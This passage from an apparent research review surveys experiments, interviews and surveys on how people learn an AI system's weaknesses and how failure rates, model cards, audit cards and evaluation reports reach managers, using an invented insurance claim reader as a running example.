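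After the lessons, 18 of the 20 participants were better at anticipating when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (a standardised difference of 0.88). However, the study had no untaught comparison group and used the same questions before and after the lessons, and the participants were doctoral students and their friends. The lessons also made judgements worse on some subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct judgements fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied warnings where they did not fit.

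Stringham and colleagues suggest two measures for deciding which weaknesses to teach. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in a group of cases divided by the number of right ones. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. Here are both for the claim reader:

| Condition | Error ratio | Coverage at office A | Coverage at office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | 0.04 | 46% | 6% |
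| Faint scan | 0.14 | 21% | 13% |
| Phone photograph | 0.33 | 22% | 39% |
| Handwritten form | 0.67 | 12% | 42% |

Stringham and colleagues required an error ratio of at least 0.5, though they say that a lower threshold may suit high-stakes uses. Only handwriting meets the 0.5 threshold here. A warning about handwriting would cover 42% of the errors at office B but only 12% at office A. No simple warning would help staff at office A find the errors on clean scans.

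As models improve, fewer of their errors may fall into groups that people can learn to recognise. In school mathematics, five types of problem met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one type met it for the newer GPT-4o, covering 11.2% of its errors. Both models are old, so an organisation should check whether its current system's errors still cluster before training staff to look for them.

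### Letting people find the errors themselves

Another approach is to give people practice at finding a system's mistakes. In He, Bharos and Gadiraju's experiment, 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. Between two batches of ten reviews, about three-quarters of the participants "debugged" the AI on eight practice reviews. They checked its advice and the words it had highlighted as evidence, then learned what they had missed. The others judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

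| Measure, among people who debugged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong (RAIR) | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong (RSR) | 64% | 61% |

After the debugging practice, people relied on the AI less. They rejected more of its good advice and were no better at resisting its bad advice. Accepting every suggestion would have given them a score of 80%. They estimated that the AI was right about 60% of the time both before and after the practice, so debugging did not correct their low opinion of it.

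He and colleagues suspect that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses left a bad impression. The choice of practice cases may have made this worse, because the AI was wrong on half of the practice cases but only a fifth of the other cases. A failure profile could mislead a manager in the same way if it gives handwriting as much space as clean scans and omits how often each appears in deployment.

But the drop may have had another cause. The changes did not differ significantly between people who debugged and people who did not, and participants may have tired during sessions that averaged 51 minutes. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), by contrast, people who corrected a system's errors trusted it less than people who did not, whether or not its accuracy changed.

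People can also lose confidence in a system without understanding why. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) describes how 32 participants reacted to a check that compared a model's results with those of a clinical trial. Their confidence in the model and the treatment fell when the check failed and rose when it succeeded, although the changes were statistically significant in only one of three scenarios. Twenty of the 32 were unsure what the check involved or described it incorrectly.

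### Help with each individual answer

A system can also give people information about each answer as it appears. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of such information. In one study, 100 students each solved ten visual pattern puzzles. One group of 20 worked alone, and four groups of 20 saw an AI's answer. Of those four groups, one also saw an explanation written by a language model, one saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the answer, and one saw the probability the AI gave to each option.

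The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Cohen and colleagues counted a recovery when a participant rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one. People shown explanations recovered from 13 of 80 wrong answers (16.2%), and people shown probabilities recovered from 30 of 80 (37.5%). The overall difference between the four groups was not statistically significant (p = .055). The explanation and probability groups also saw answers from different AI models, so the format may not have caused the gap between them. None of the additions to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy over seeing the answer alone.

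In another study, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the US law school admission test. This time explanations did better than probabilities:

| Information shown with the AI's answer | Puzzles: accepted right answers | Puzzles: recovered from wrong ones | Law school test: accepted right answers | Law school test: recovered from wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
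| Predicted probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Cohen and colleagues report significant differences in both recovery and accuracy on the law school test, but the two test statistics are identical, so one of them is probably a mistake. They also note that the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on this test. A probability can warn people only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong, and testers can check this before staff see the probabilities.

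Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer to each puzzle, then its explanation. Accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8% when the explanation appeared, while average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

### From single cases to deployment decisions

Only one of these four main studies, by Cabrera and colleagues, compared specific failure information with an overall accuracy figure, and it found a clear advantage for the specific information only with the woodpeckers. None of the four compared specific information with a general warning such as "this system can make mistakes". Specific information should in principle do better than such a warning, which gives the clerk no reason to be more suspicious of handwriting than of a clean scan, but this advantage remains largely untested.

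Applying these results to a deployment decision is a larger step still, because participants judged one case at a time, whereas a manager approves a system for thousands of cases. In some ways the manager's task is easier. People who distrusted the AI's verdict on a hotel review still had to decide whether the review was fake, but the insurer's manager only has to decide whether the system or a person should read the handwriting.

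A rule set in advance may also work better than leaving each decision to the user. After the experiment, Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been under a rule that used the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% that the same students achieved. The researchers did not test the rule on new people.

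In other ways the manager's task is harder. People who received warnings about fake reviews improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each review, or roughly 18 points over the experiment, but a manager may approve only one such system and see no results for months. The consequences are also larger, since approving the claim reader for handwriting at office B adds 80 errors per 1,000 forms.

How much staff rely on the model in single cases still matters if the manager's plan depends on them checking its output. The earlier calculation for office B assumed that staff would read photographs and handwriting from scratch, which would remove 155 errors per 1,000 forms. If they only checked the model's readings and caught 37.5% of the errors, about 97 of the 155 would remain. Clerks are probably better at reading forms than students are at hard puzzles. But the woodpecker result shows that people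 can accept errors they would have avoided on their own, so the insurer should measure the catch rate in a pilot.

Yin and colleagues describe two studies of how people judge a system by its general properties, rather than by a breakdown of where it fails. In one, Kennedy and colleagues showed people pairs of models for predicting reoffending and asked which they preferred. People paid most attention to the amount of training data, the source of the model and its stated accuracy. In the other, Kay and colleagues surveyed people on whether a classifier's performance was acceptable for uses such as monitoring electricity. People gave more weight to the share of real cases it found than to the share of its alarms that were correct.

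### An experiment on approval

Researchers could test failure profiles directly by asking managers, buyers and officials to decide how to use several invented systems. Everyone would see the overall accuracy, the deployment mix and the cost of an error. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to receive nothing more, a general warning, or the failure profile. Participants could approve each system for all cases, have staff handle cases under some conditions, or reject the system. Because the researchers would know the true failure rates, they could calculate the cost of every choice.

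The set should include two systems with the same overall accuracy but different patterns of failure. The claim reader and its rival, which fails equally often in every condition, would be a suitable pair because the best arrangement at office B differs between them.

The set should also include a system with an alarming failure rate in a rare condition, such as handwriting at office A, to identify managers who simply become more cautious. If an error costs as much as 5 manual readings, the best arrangement there costs the equivalent of about 312 manual readings per 1,000 forms. A manager who rejected the system because of its 40% failure rate on handwriting would have staff read all 1,000. If the profile led managers to reject good and bad systems alike, it would lower trust without improving their choices.

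Such an experiment would have to be much larger than most of those above. If 50% of managers given only the overall figure chose correctly, compared with 65% of those given the profile, researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with each person making one decision. They would need fewer people if each person made several decisions.

Managers in real organisations also face pressure to launch systems. The researchers could simulate this by paying half the participants a bonus for every system they approve. This would test whether a profile still improves decisions when the reader has a reason to ignore it.

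## Interviews and surveys inside organisations

In an experiment, researchers show every participant the figures, but in an organisation a tester may leave them out of the slides, or a manager may not follow the presentation. Evidence on what happens inside organisations comes mostly from interviews and surveys, in which people describe their own work.

### Data scientists and subject experts at one company

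For *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022), Suh, Appleby and colleagues interviewed 13 staff at Novartis, a pharmaceutical company where three of the researchers worked. Seven were data scientists, who build predictive models. The other six were subject experts, who use the models' results in fields such as drug safety, quality assurance and finance. The experts did not build models, but all had at least some familiarity with data science.

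The interviews lasted about an hour and covered regression models, which predict a number such as a price. Everyone answered the same questions: what they would need to know about a new model before recommending it, how they had judged earlier models, and how the two groups could communicate better.

The median data scientist mentioned performance metrics 11 times, and the median expert 3.5 times. One expert described "a great deal of skepticism" about scores and wanted to know how data scientists had calculated them and what the highest and lowest possible scores were. Another said it was sometimes hard to know whether a higher or lower number was better. A label such as "failure rate" at least makes the direction clear, unlike "robustness score: 0.88".

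The two groups also used some of the same words differently. Experts used "value" to mean what a model was worth to the business, while data scientists used it to mean a number. Experts used "results" for everything about a model's performance, including its limitations, while data scientists used narrower terms. A manager at the insurer who asks for "the results" may therefore expect to hear about handwriting, and assume it causes no problems if nobody mentions it.

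Confusion can easily go unnoticed. One expert did not always feel confident asking questions, and said that people who use models would often be "too embarrassed" to admit they were confused. A data scientist described keeping definitions of mathematical terms on slides at the end of a presentation and turning to them if someone asked, which does not help people who are too embarrassed to ask.

Presenters may also fail to notice what their listeners don't understand. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, mostly data scientists, about how they make models understandable. According to Suh and colleagues' summary, data scientists found it difficult to judge how much the subject experts already knew. If the listeners don't say what they are missing, both sides may leave the meeting believing that the explanation was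 understood.

Hong and colleagues also found that people explain models partly to build trust between colleagues, as well as trust in the model. A manager who doubts a 12% failure rate may distrust the tester, and more detail about the test might not resolve that distrust. The interviewees described explanation as something people negotiate while they plan, build and deploy a model, so a single presentation just before launch comes late in the process.

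All six experts in Suh and colleagues' study said it was essential to know how and when a model might not meet their needs, particularly at the start of a project. One explained that his team could then change its plans or look for another model. Another, thinking of a model that predicts water quality, wanted to know its exact limitations before telling anyone that the water was safe to drink.

Interviewees, especially the data scientists, often complained about disagreements over what counted as good enough. One data scientist described improving a model for months and then hearing, "isn't it still too much [error]?" An expert said his team had supplied all the data the data scientists needed and could not see why the model still fell short. Data scientists reported such disappointments even when they felt they had met most or all of the criteria agreed at the start. Setting acceptance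 criteria in advance therefore doesn't guarantee agreement later, because the criteria may leave out something users care about, such as how serious each error is.

The groups differed over demonstrations too. Five of the six experts preferred an interactive presentation, and all six wanted to try their own inputs. One data scientist warned that audiences at demonstrations asked about colours and labels instead of data collection or model performance. A manager who tries three clean forms and sees them all read correctly would also learn very little about how the model handles faint scans.

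### Nine guidelines and how experts rated them

Suh and colleagues turned these complaints into nine guidelines for presenting a model. They treat charts as a medium the two groups share, much as Grinnell's collectors and biologists shared the map of California. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Guideline | What the insurer's tester could do |
|---|---|
| Annotate charts with a clear story | Write "one phone photograph in four has an error" on the chart |
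| Provide a range of comparisons | Put the clerks' error rate next to the model's |
| Explain overall metrics visually | Show 200 small forms with the 24 failures in red |
| Point out unusual cases and give known or plausible reasons | Show a photograph that the model misread because of glare |
| Describe the data and how the team processed it | Say which scanners produced the faint scans |
| State limitations and blind spots, especially when replacing an existing method | Begin with the 40% failure rate on handwriting |
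| Start slowly and offer to speed up | Agree on what counts as an error before showing any rates |
| Send definitions and illustrations in advance | Circulate one page the day before |
| Use real-life examples | Follow one misread form through to the wrong payment |

Following the guideline on comparisons would add the clerks' error rate, which the insurer's profile lacks. A 12% failure rate on faint scans would be alarming if clerks misread 2% of them, but an improvement if clerks misread 15%. The experts asked for this kind of comparison, and one said that data scientists should explain how the current method works and why the new model might be better.

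The advice to give "plausible" reasons for unusual cases is riskier. A tester who guesses that worn-out scanners cause the faint scans may persuade the insurer to buy new scanners, when the real cause is pale ink. The tester should say which explanations are guesses.

About six months later, four of the six experts came back for a second interview to try out the guidelines. They heard two presentations, each about replacing a model already in use with a new one. In the first, about the fuel economy of cars, the researchers showed a table of standard metrics without charts. In the second, about house prices, they applied the guidelines by defining the terms, describing the data, giving examples of where the new model did worse than the old one and adding four charts. The experts then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each addition had helped them interpret the model's performance.

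| Addition | Average rating from four experts |
|---|---|
| Heatmap of errors in different groups of cases | 7.0 |
| Examples of the new model's weaknesses | 6.75 |
| Description of the data | 6.5 |
| Scatterplot of predicted and actual values | 6.5 |
| Definitions of terms and metrics | 6.25 |
| Histograms of predicted and actual values | 6.0 |
| Slide inviting questions | 5.5 |
| Bar chart of the error in every case | 2.75 |

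The examples of weaknesses scored highest among the additions that were not charts, averaging 6.75 across four raters (three ratings of 7 and one of 6). The description of the data averaged 6.5, just one point less in total, so the order near the top means very little. The bar chart's low score is more informative. The chart looked much the same for both models, and the experts could not tell what to conclude from it.

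The heatmap is the closest thing in the study to a failure profile. It divides the cases into groups and uses colour to show the size of the errors in each group, next to the same chart for the old model. All four experts gave it the top rating. One said it showed where the models had the most errors, and another said he could see immediately which model was better.

Suh and colleagues advise leaving out charts that do not tell an obvious story. That is sensible for a chart like this one, but a tester who drops every condition in which two systems perform equally well would exaggerate the differences between them. A short sentence saying that the systems did equally well on clean scans avoids this.

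The ratings do not show that the guidelines led to better choices. The experts had to choose between the old and new models, but Suh and colleagues do not report what they chose. The new model was better in both cases, so someone who always preferred new models would have chosen correctly without looking at the charts. All four experts also heard the improved presentation second, on a different subject. They may have rated it generously because they were talking to its designers, although they did criticise the bar chart.

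Their comments do count against the fear that an honest account of a model's weaknesses will make people lose faith in it, which is one reason for hiding them. One expert said that a more nuanced presentation could give confidence. Another said that the second presentation let him take a "more calculated risk", while with the first he was "just dependent on what limited information is provided". He also said that explanations of poor performance helped him decide whether a model was "a straight no-go". It is encouraging that these people wanted information that might make them reject a model. But in an experiment by He and colleagues, people who practised finding an AI's errors then rejected more of its good advice, so people who welcome such information may not use it well.

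Novartis has begun to adopt the guidelines, and Suh and colleagues report, without giving figures, that its experts now ask more questions and are more engaged. They also describe an interactive system that the experts adopted only after the team matched it to the kinds of chart they could already read. The company now plans to introduce new kinds of chart slowly, so that people become fluent in one at a time.

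### When nobody tests for attacks

Often there were no findings about hostile attacks to report to managers, because nobody had looked for any. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft team's interviews at 28 organisations. At each one, the team interviewed a developer of machine-learning models and a member of the security staff. Most of the organisations were large, and 22 were in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 25 out of 28.) Only five of the 28 reported a working knowledge of hostile attacks.

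All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems was important to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, so what an organisation says about the importance of security is a poor guide to what it will do. One security analyst was more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". That may have been a reasonable priority in 2020.

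Some people assumed that someone else had tested for robustness. Many security analysts expected widely used machine-learning software to be secure against attack because large companies such as Google and Facebook had released it. A respondent whose organisation rented its machine-learning service expected the provider to take care of robustness. If the provider leaves testing of the finished application to the customer, neither has a result to report. An insurer that uses software to read claims, for example, can avoid this by asking the developer for the attack success rate and details of the test that produced it.

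One engineer did not expect any system to be immune to attack, but wanted to know its expected performance, how it might fail and what the worst outcome would be, which is nearly everything that a failure profile contains. Siva Kumar and colleagues left out failures that nobody causes deliberately, such as blurred images and changes in population, so their interviews do not show whether organisations handled those any better.

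A later, larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), collected questionnaires from 139 practitioners, most of them engineers, researchers or data scientists. Some had experienced attacks on their models, but respondents seemed more concerned about ordinary security problems, such as unauthorised access. Organisations that had faced threats or expected to become targets had more defences.

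Survey respondents who knew more about attacks on machine learning were also more concerned about them. Knowledge may raise concern, or people who are already concerned may learn more. Either way, the answer a manager gets about whether attacks are a serious risk will depend partly on which colleague they ask. The survey may overstate general awareness. Nine people declined to take part after seeing the questionnaire, because they felt they knew too little, had no experience of the subject or did not think it relevant to their work.

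When practitioners dismissed an attack, they often said that the way their organisation used the model made it infeasible. That can be a good reason, and one that an outside tester might not know. Practitioners also tended to confuse attacks with accidental failures. The difference matters to a manager reading a failure rate, because an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people about the same subject. They found that a key obstacle was a lack of exposure to such attacks and to the tools for dealing with them, and they recommended education. This summary comes from *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which set out to compare professionals with students.

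Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Participants with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks, while a machine-learning background was not significantly related to concern. This contrast is weak evidence because the researchers ran six such tests on 12 people, and neither result for security background would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

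About two-thirds of the professionals thought that security measures would affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance. If the insurer's technical staff agree, they may describe a defence to the manager mainly as a loss of accuracy. The tester should then measure both the loss of accuracy and the protection gained, so the manager can compare, for example, two more errors per 1,000 forms with a fall in the attack success rate from 1% to 0.1%.

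In the second part of the study, which concerned teaching, fifteen students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two puzzles in which they fed text to a model that learned from its users. In the harder one, they had to corrupt a bakery's chatbot until it mistook one product for another. Afterwards, more of them than before disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The students were volunteers interested in security, and there was no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence about managers.

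Carrying out an attack in front of a manager who finds attacks futuristic may help persuade them. A demonstration can prove that an attack is possible, but it can't show how often the attack works. A manager who watches hidden text turn £450 into £4,500 on a claim form also needs to know whether the tester tried three texts or 3,000 before one worked.

### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

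The most recent survey covers robustness as a whole, including unintended failures. Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 papers and derived 43 requirements for a robustness audit, grouped into 16 categories. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". This figure is the share of ratings, not the share of practitioners who accepted the whole list.

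The category on communication came ninth of the 16, with 81.6% agreement. It requires dashboards and other charts that show the robustness measures, their changes over time and any problems. It also requires a written report that sets out what the auditors tested, what they found, what limits their conclusion and what problems remain. A separate category on accessibility covers clear summaries for non-technical readers, with the technical detail available to those qualified to examine it.

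| Requirement | Agreed, of 128 | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written report on risks, evidence and conclusions | 111 (87%) | 9 | 8 |
| Accessible tools, charts and documents | 104 (81%) | 15 | 9 |
| Dashboards and charts | 98 (77%) | 18 | 12 |
| Involving people according to the risk | 92 (72%) | 25 | 11 |

The written report had the third-highest agreement of all 43 requirements. Respondents' comments suggest why some were less enthusiastic about dashboards. One considered them optional, and two others stressed that a dashboard must not replace a documented body of evidence. A dashboard might show the insurer this week's failure rate on photographs, but the report would need to explain who counted the failures and how they defined a failure.

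The respondent who thought dashboards optional also questioned whether accessibility should be as mandatory as the other requirements. Several others emphasised suiting communication to its audience. Even an accurate report cannot help a manager decide if the manager cannot follow it, although an auditor could reasonably put the accuracy of the evidence first.

Practitioners gave the least support to the requirement to decide how much to involve different people based on how a failure would affect them, what they know and what authority they have. Its category, the involvement of users, experts and others, also ranked last. Practitioners were therefore somewhat keener to tell other people about the findings than to involve them in the audit. At the insurer, the head of the post room would receive a polished report based on the tester's guess at the deployment mix.

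More respondents (107 of the 128) supported rules on who is responsible when an audit finds a problem. Owotogbe and colleagues want such rules to state who investigates, who decides on corrective action, who approves continued use and who must be informed. These rules may do more than any chart to prevent a finding from getting lost, because they make one person responsible for sending it and another for responding.

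Small differences between the ratings deserve little weight. Agreement ranged only from 72% to 88% across the 43 requirements, and the statements were hard to reject. Respondents could agree that an audit "should document robustness risks, evidence, and conclusions" without giving up anything else. Asking them to choose between spending a week on a summary for managers and spending it on 500 more tests would reveal more about their priorities.

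The sample also limits what the survey can show. Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people found on GitHub and LinkedIn, and about 8% replied. Of the respondents whose answers they used, 57% were between 18 and 24 years old, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Many had run robustness tests, but probably few had much experience of presenting the results to a board. Owotogbe and colleagues state that nobody has yet evaluated how effective the requirements are in real audits.

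### Who speaks for the managers

Few participants in these studies had the job of approving or withdrawing a system, and most of what the studies report about managers' needs comes from people other than the managers.

| Study | Who answered | Closest to a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 7 data scientists and 6 subject experts | The experts, who recommend or use models |
| Hong and colleagues | 22 people, mostly data scientists | 2 product managers and some heads of technical teams |
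| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Developers and security staff at 28 organisations | None identified |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners, mostly technical | 3 product owners and at least one chief executive |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals and 15 students | None identified |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | 128 practitioners, including engineers and data scientists | AI auditors |

Suh and colleagues distinguish their subject experts from executives. The experts worked with data at least once a week, and the researchers chose them for their experience with such models. An executive who sees one model a year may need more basic explanations and have less patience for them. The few managers in the other samples answered alongside engineers, so their views cannot be separated from the rest.

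Treating technical staff as neutral witnesses would be a mistake. A data scientist who says that audiences care only about the colours of a chart may be describing a poor audience or a poor presentation. Suh and colleagues interviewed both sides, and the experts in the audience said they were embarrassed to ask questions, which is another possible explanation for their silence. Without the experts' account, a reader would probably have concluded that the audience needed training.

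People do not always describe their own behaviour accurately. One expert said she had not always felt confident asking questions. Six months later, she said she would speak up if she didn't understand something, so she did not need a slide inviting questions. She may have gained confidence, or she may have found it easier to admit the problem in general terms than in front of the presenter. Preferences can also mislead. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the display that people read best was not the one they found easiest.

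Interviews are nevertheless good at revealing problems that an experimenter would not think to test, such as the definitions that nobody asks to see. Interviews can also show which information people lack. The experts at Novartis, for example, all asked to be told the model's weaknesses. Experiments are needed to find out whether a heatmap or a written list of weaknesses leads to better decisions.

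Researchers can also observe people at work. Suh and colleagues describe fieldwork by Passi and Jackson, who spent six months with a corporate data science team and recorded its frustration with colleagues who did not trust its results. Suh and colleagues would like similar studies to follow a model from development to adoption and record whether their guidelines affect the outcome. Such a study should not count every adoption as a success, because a clear presentation of the claim reader's 40% failure rate on handwriting ought to persuade office B not to use it for handwritten forms.

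## What model documentation and evaluation reports tell their readers

The experts at Novartis could question the data scientists who built their models, though some were too embarrassed to. An outside buyer or official usually has only the documents that a developer or evaluator has published. Researchers have proposed several standard formats for these documents, partly to help people who did not run the tests.

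### Model cards and their readers

The best-known form is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). This short document accompanies a trained model and describes its purpose, its data, its performance and the uses it is unsuited to. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, equipment and surroundings, and for combinations of these. A card for the X-ray classifier might give separate failure rates for women, for bedside scanners, and for women scanned at the bedside.

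A card completed this way would contain much of a failure profile, but the hospital would still have to add its own deployment mix. Many cards contain far less. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) notes that a card takes a lot of work to write and that developers often omit the performance breakdown and the unintended uses.

They also studied whether people understand a standard model card. In their first set of interviews, ten experts in fields such as machine learning and AI ethics read the card for a sentiment analysis model, which labels text as positive or negative. All ten doubted that a reader without their training would understand the card or know how to act on it. One said it looked more like the summary of an academic paper.

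The second set of interviews involved 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Almost half could not correctly say what the model did. Four thought it was a general text classifier and could not predict what kind of answer it would give. One thought the dataset was the model. Three of those who got it right were unsure. The analysts struggled partly because they had to combine information from two model cards, one for a general language model and one for the version adapted to sentiment analysis.

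These analysts were probably better prepared than most board members. Half used programming tools at least weekly, and their job titles included data scientist and machine-learning developer. Readers who do not know what a model is for will find little use in a table of its failure rates.

Crisan and colleagues then showed the analysts an interactive card designed around the experts' comments. It displayed the model's task prominently, used less jargon, and added charts, definitions and warnings. Readers could also type in their own sentences and dispute the model's answers. Eighteen of the 20 found this card easier to read and understand, and participants preferred it with or without the interactive parts. However, everyone saw the standard card before the demonstration of the new one, so they already had some idea of what the model did. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the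 standard card's faults than of the new card's success.

One of the experts thought the model did well on a group of sentences, then noticed how few sentences the group contained and changed their mind. Readers of a failure profile could easily make the same mistake. The interactive card warns readers when a group is too small, and the insurer's profile could do the same. Six failures on 50 faint scans give the same 12% failure rate as 24 on 200, but the interval for the 50 scans, 5.6% to 23.8%, is about twice as wide.

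### Who tested the system, and on what terms

A model card usually comes from the developer, who wants people to use the model, so readers need to know about the tester as well as the test to judge how far to believe the results. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 papers on AI evaluation and lists six kinds of information a report should give. It then scores 20 reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, on how much of this information they give (0 for none, 1 for minimal, 2 for comprehensive). The examples in the table are invented.

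| Information | Example for the claim reader | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested it | The tester's experience with handwriting | 0.75 |
| What they tested | The model alone, or the model with the insurer's software | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | What counted as an error | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Whether fraud filters were on, and how long the tester had | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the tester | 0.15 |
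| Review and communication | Who checked the report, and where to send corrections | 1.10 |

The reports scored lowest on two subjects that a reader cannot work out from the results. Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access and resources, and only three gave any about how the developer chose or paid the testers. No report covered either subject comprehensively.

A tester's access to a system can change what a result means. Suppose a report states that hidden text never altered the amount on a claim form. If the tester had time for only 20 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is still 13.9%. That bound doesn't apply to the insurer's version if fraud filters were on during the test and the insurer's version has none. Payment also matters, because a tester who hopes for more work from the developer has a reason to choose mild tests. This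 doesn't prove that the tests were mild, but a buyer who knows about it can check more carefully how severe they were.

Staufer and colleagues also want reports to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. Eight of the 20 reports stated no assumptions. In the insurer's case, an unstated assumption might be that customers photograph their forms in good light. A report should also state what would make its results out of date, such as retraining the model, and include an executive summary for non-technical readers.

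The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the tests were. A report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The developer's name isn't a reliable guide to disclosure either, since the averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

### One record for two kinds of reader

An audit card gives every reader the same document, but *Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, describes a website that presents the same evidence in two ways. The website's creators belong to a group of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*. The website combines published test results with descriptions of the benchmarks that produced them. When the paper appeared, the website covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.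 It includes only language models, so the X-ray classifier would not be on it.

The software first matches the different names people use for the same model or benchmark. It then files each score under up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a collection, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark (a "split") and the metric. Someone who reads that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, for example, can find out which version of the test and which subset of the questions the score covers. The same structure could hold a failure profile, with each condition as a split and the failure rate as the metric.

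The software also checks the record for four kinds of problem, which the paper calls signals:

- reproducibility, or whether the record contains the settings someone would need to repeat the test;
- completeness, or how much of the expected documentation the benchmark has;
- provenance, or who reported the score and which risks are associated with the benchmark;
- comparability, or whether scores from different setups or organisations differ by more than 5% of the scale.

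Readers start in summary mode, which the designers intended for regulators, policy staff and other non-technical readers. They can switch to research mode for the technical detail.

| Subject | Research mode | Summary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Missing settings | A list of them, such as temperature | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." |
| Conflicting scores | The size of the gap and the settings that differ | A caveat in ordinary sentences |
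| Scoring | The type of metric, its lowest and highest values, and the settings of any AI judge | "Higher scores rank higher" |

Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary at random. The plain sentence about scoring would have helped the Novartis expert who could not always tell whether a higher number was better. Summary mode also shows what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended readers.

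The sentence about prompting is less successful because, though easy to understand, it can be false. For most tests, the software checks only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. If a developer publishes the exact prompt but omits the maximum length, the check fails, and the reader is wrongly told that nobody documented how the model was prompted. "The published report leaves out at least one setting needed to repeat this test" would be accurate and is four words longer.

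Summary mode can also hide disagreement between results. According to the website's quickstart guide to *Evaluation Cards*, summary mode shows the median when a model has several results on one benchmark, while the researchers' view shows the number of results, their average and their range. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%. If those were the only results, summary mode would show a median of about 41%, a score neither organisation had measured. The gap may come from different settings, or from the software treating several versions of the model as one.

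It is not yet clear how well summary mode works for its intended readers. The abstract of *Evaluation Cards* mentions 10 interviews, but the main text mentions 12 and the participant list has 12 entries. More importantly, most of the participants ran evaluations or did other technical work, and the researchers recruited them through their own contacts. The participants closest to non-specialist readers were a policy assistant in Europe and the head of policy at a non-profit organisation. Feedback was generally positive, and the head of policy called the time saved "huge". Saving time is useful, but it does not show that readers understood the scores correctly. The team plans to test usability systematically but has not yet done so.

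### Gaps in public reporting

The researchers used their collection to measure what public reports leave out. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric they counted, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside organisation had reported results. The outside organisations gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers gave none.

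If a report omits some of the test settings, the result may still be correct, but an outsider cannot repeat the test exactly to check it. A report can also list every setting for a test that is not relevant to the insurer's own forms.

According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of results now leave out at least one relevant setting. This does not necessarily mean that reporting has improved since the paper appeared, because the collection has grown to 134,652 combinations and the list of settings has changed to include items such as the number of attempts. The project's guide for policymakers still gives a figure of only about 3% for scores with complete documentation of their setup, whereas the home page implies 22%. An official who quotes either figure should give its date.

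The second finding is that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the expected documentation, or three of 28 fields. This figure needs more caution than the first because an automated system supplies most of the descriptions, and it had produced them for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description from this system were 93% complete on average, and the rest were 11% complete. The median therefore falls among benchmarks that the system had not yet described. Their creators may have documented them well in papers that the website does not draw on.

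The third finding is that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. On the current website, 92% of the pairs come from third parties. The share of results that came only from developers was highest, at 15.1%, for benchmarks that test agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It was 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

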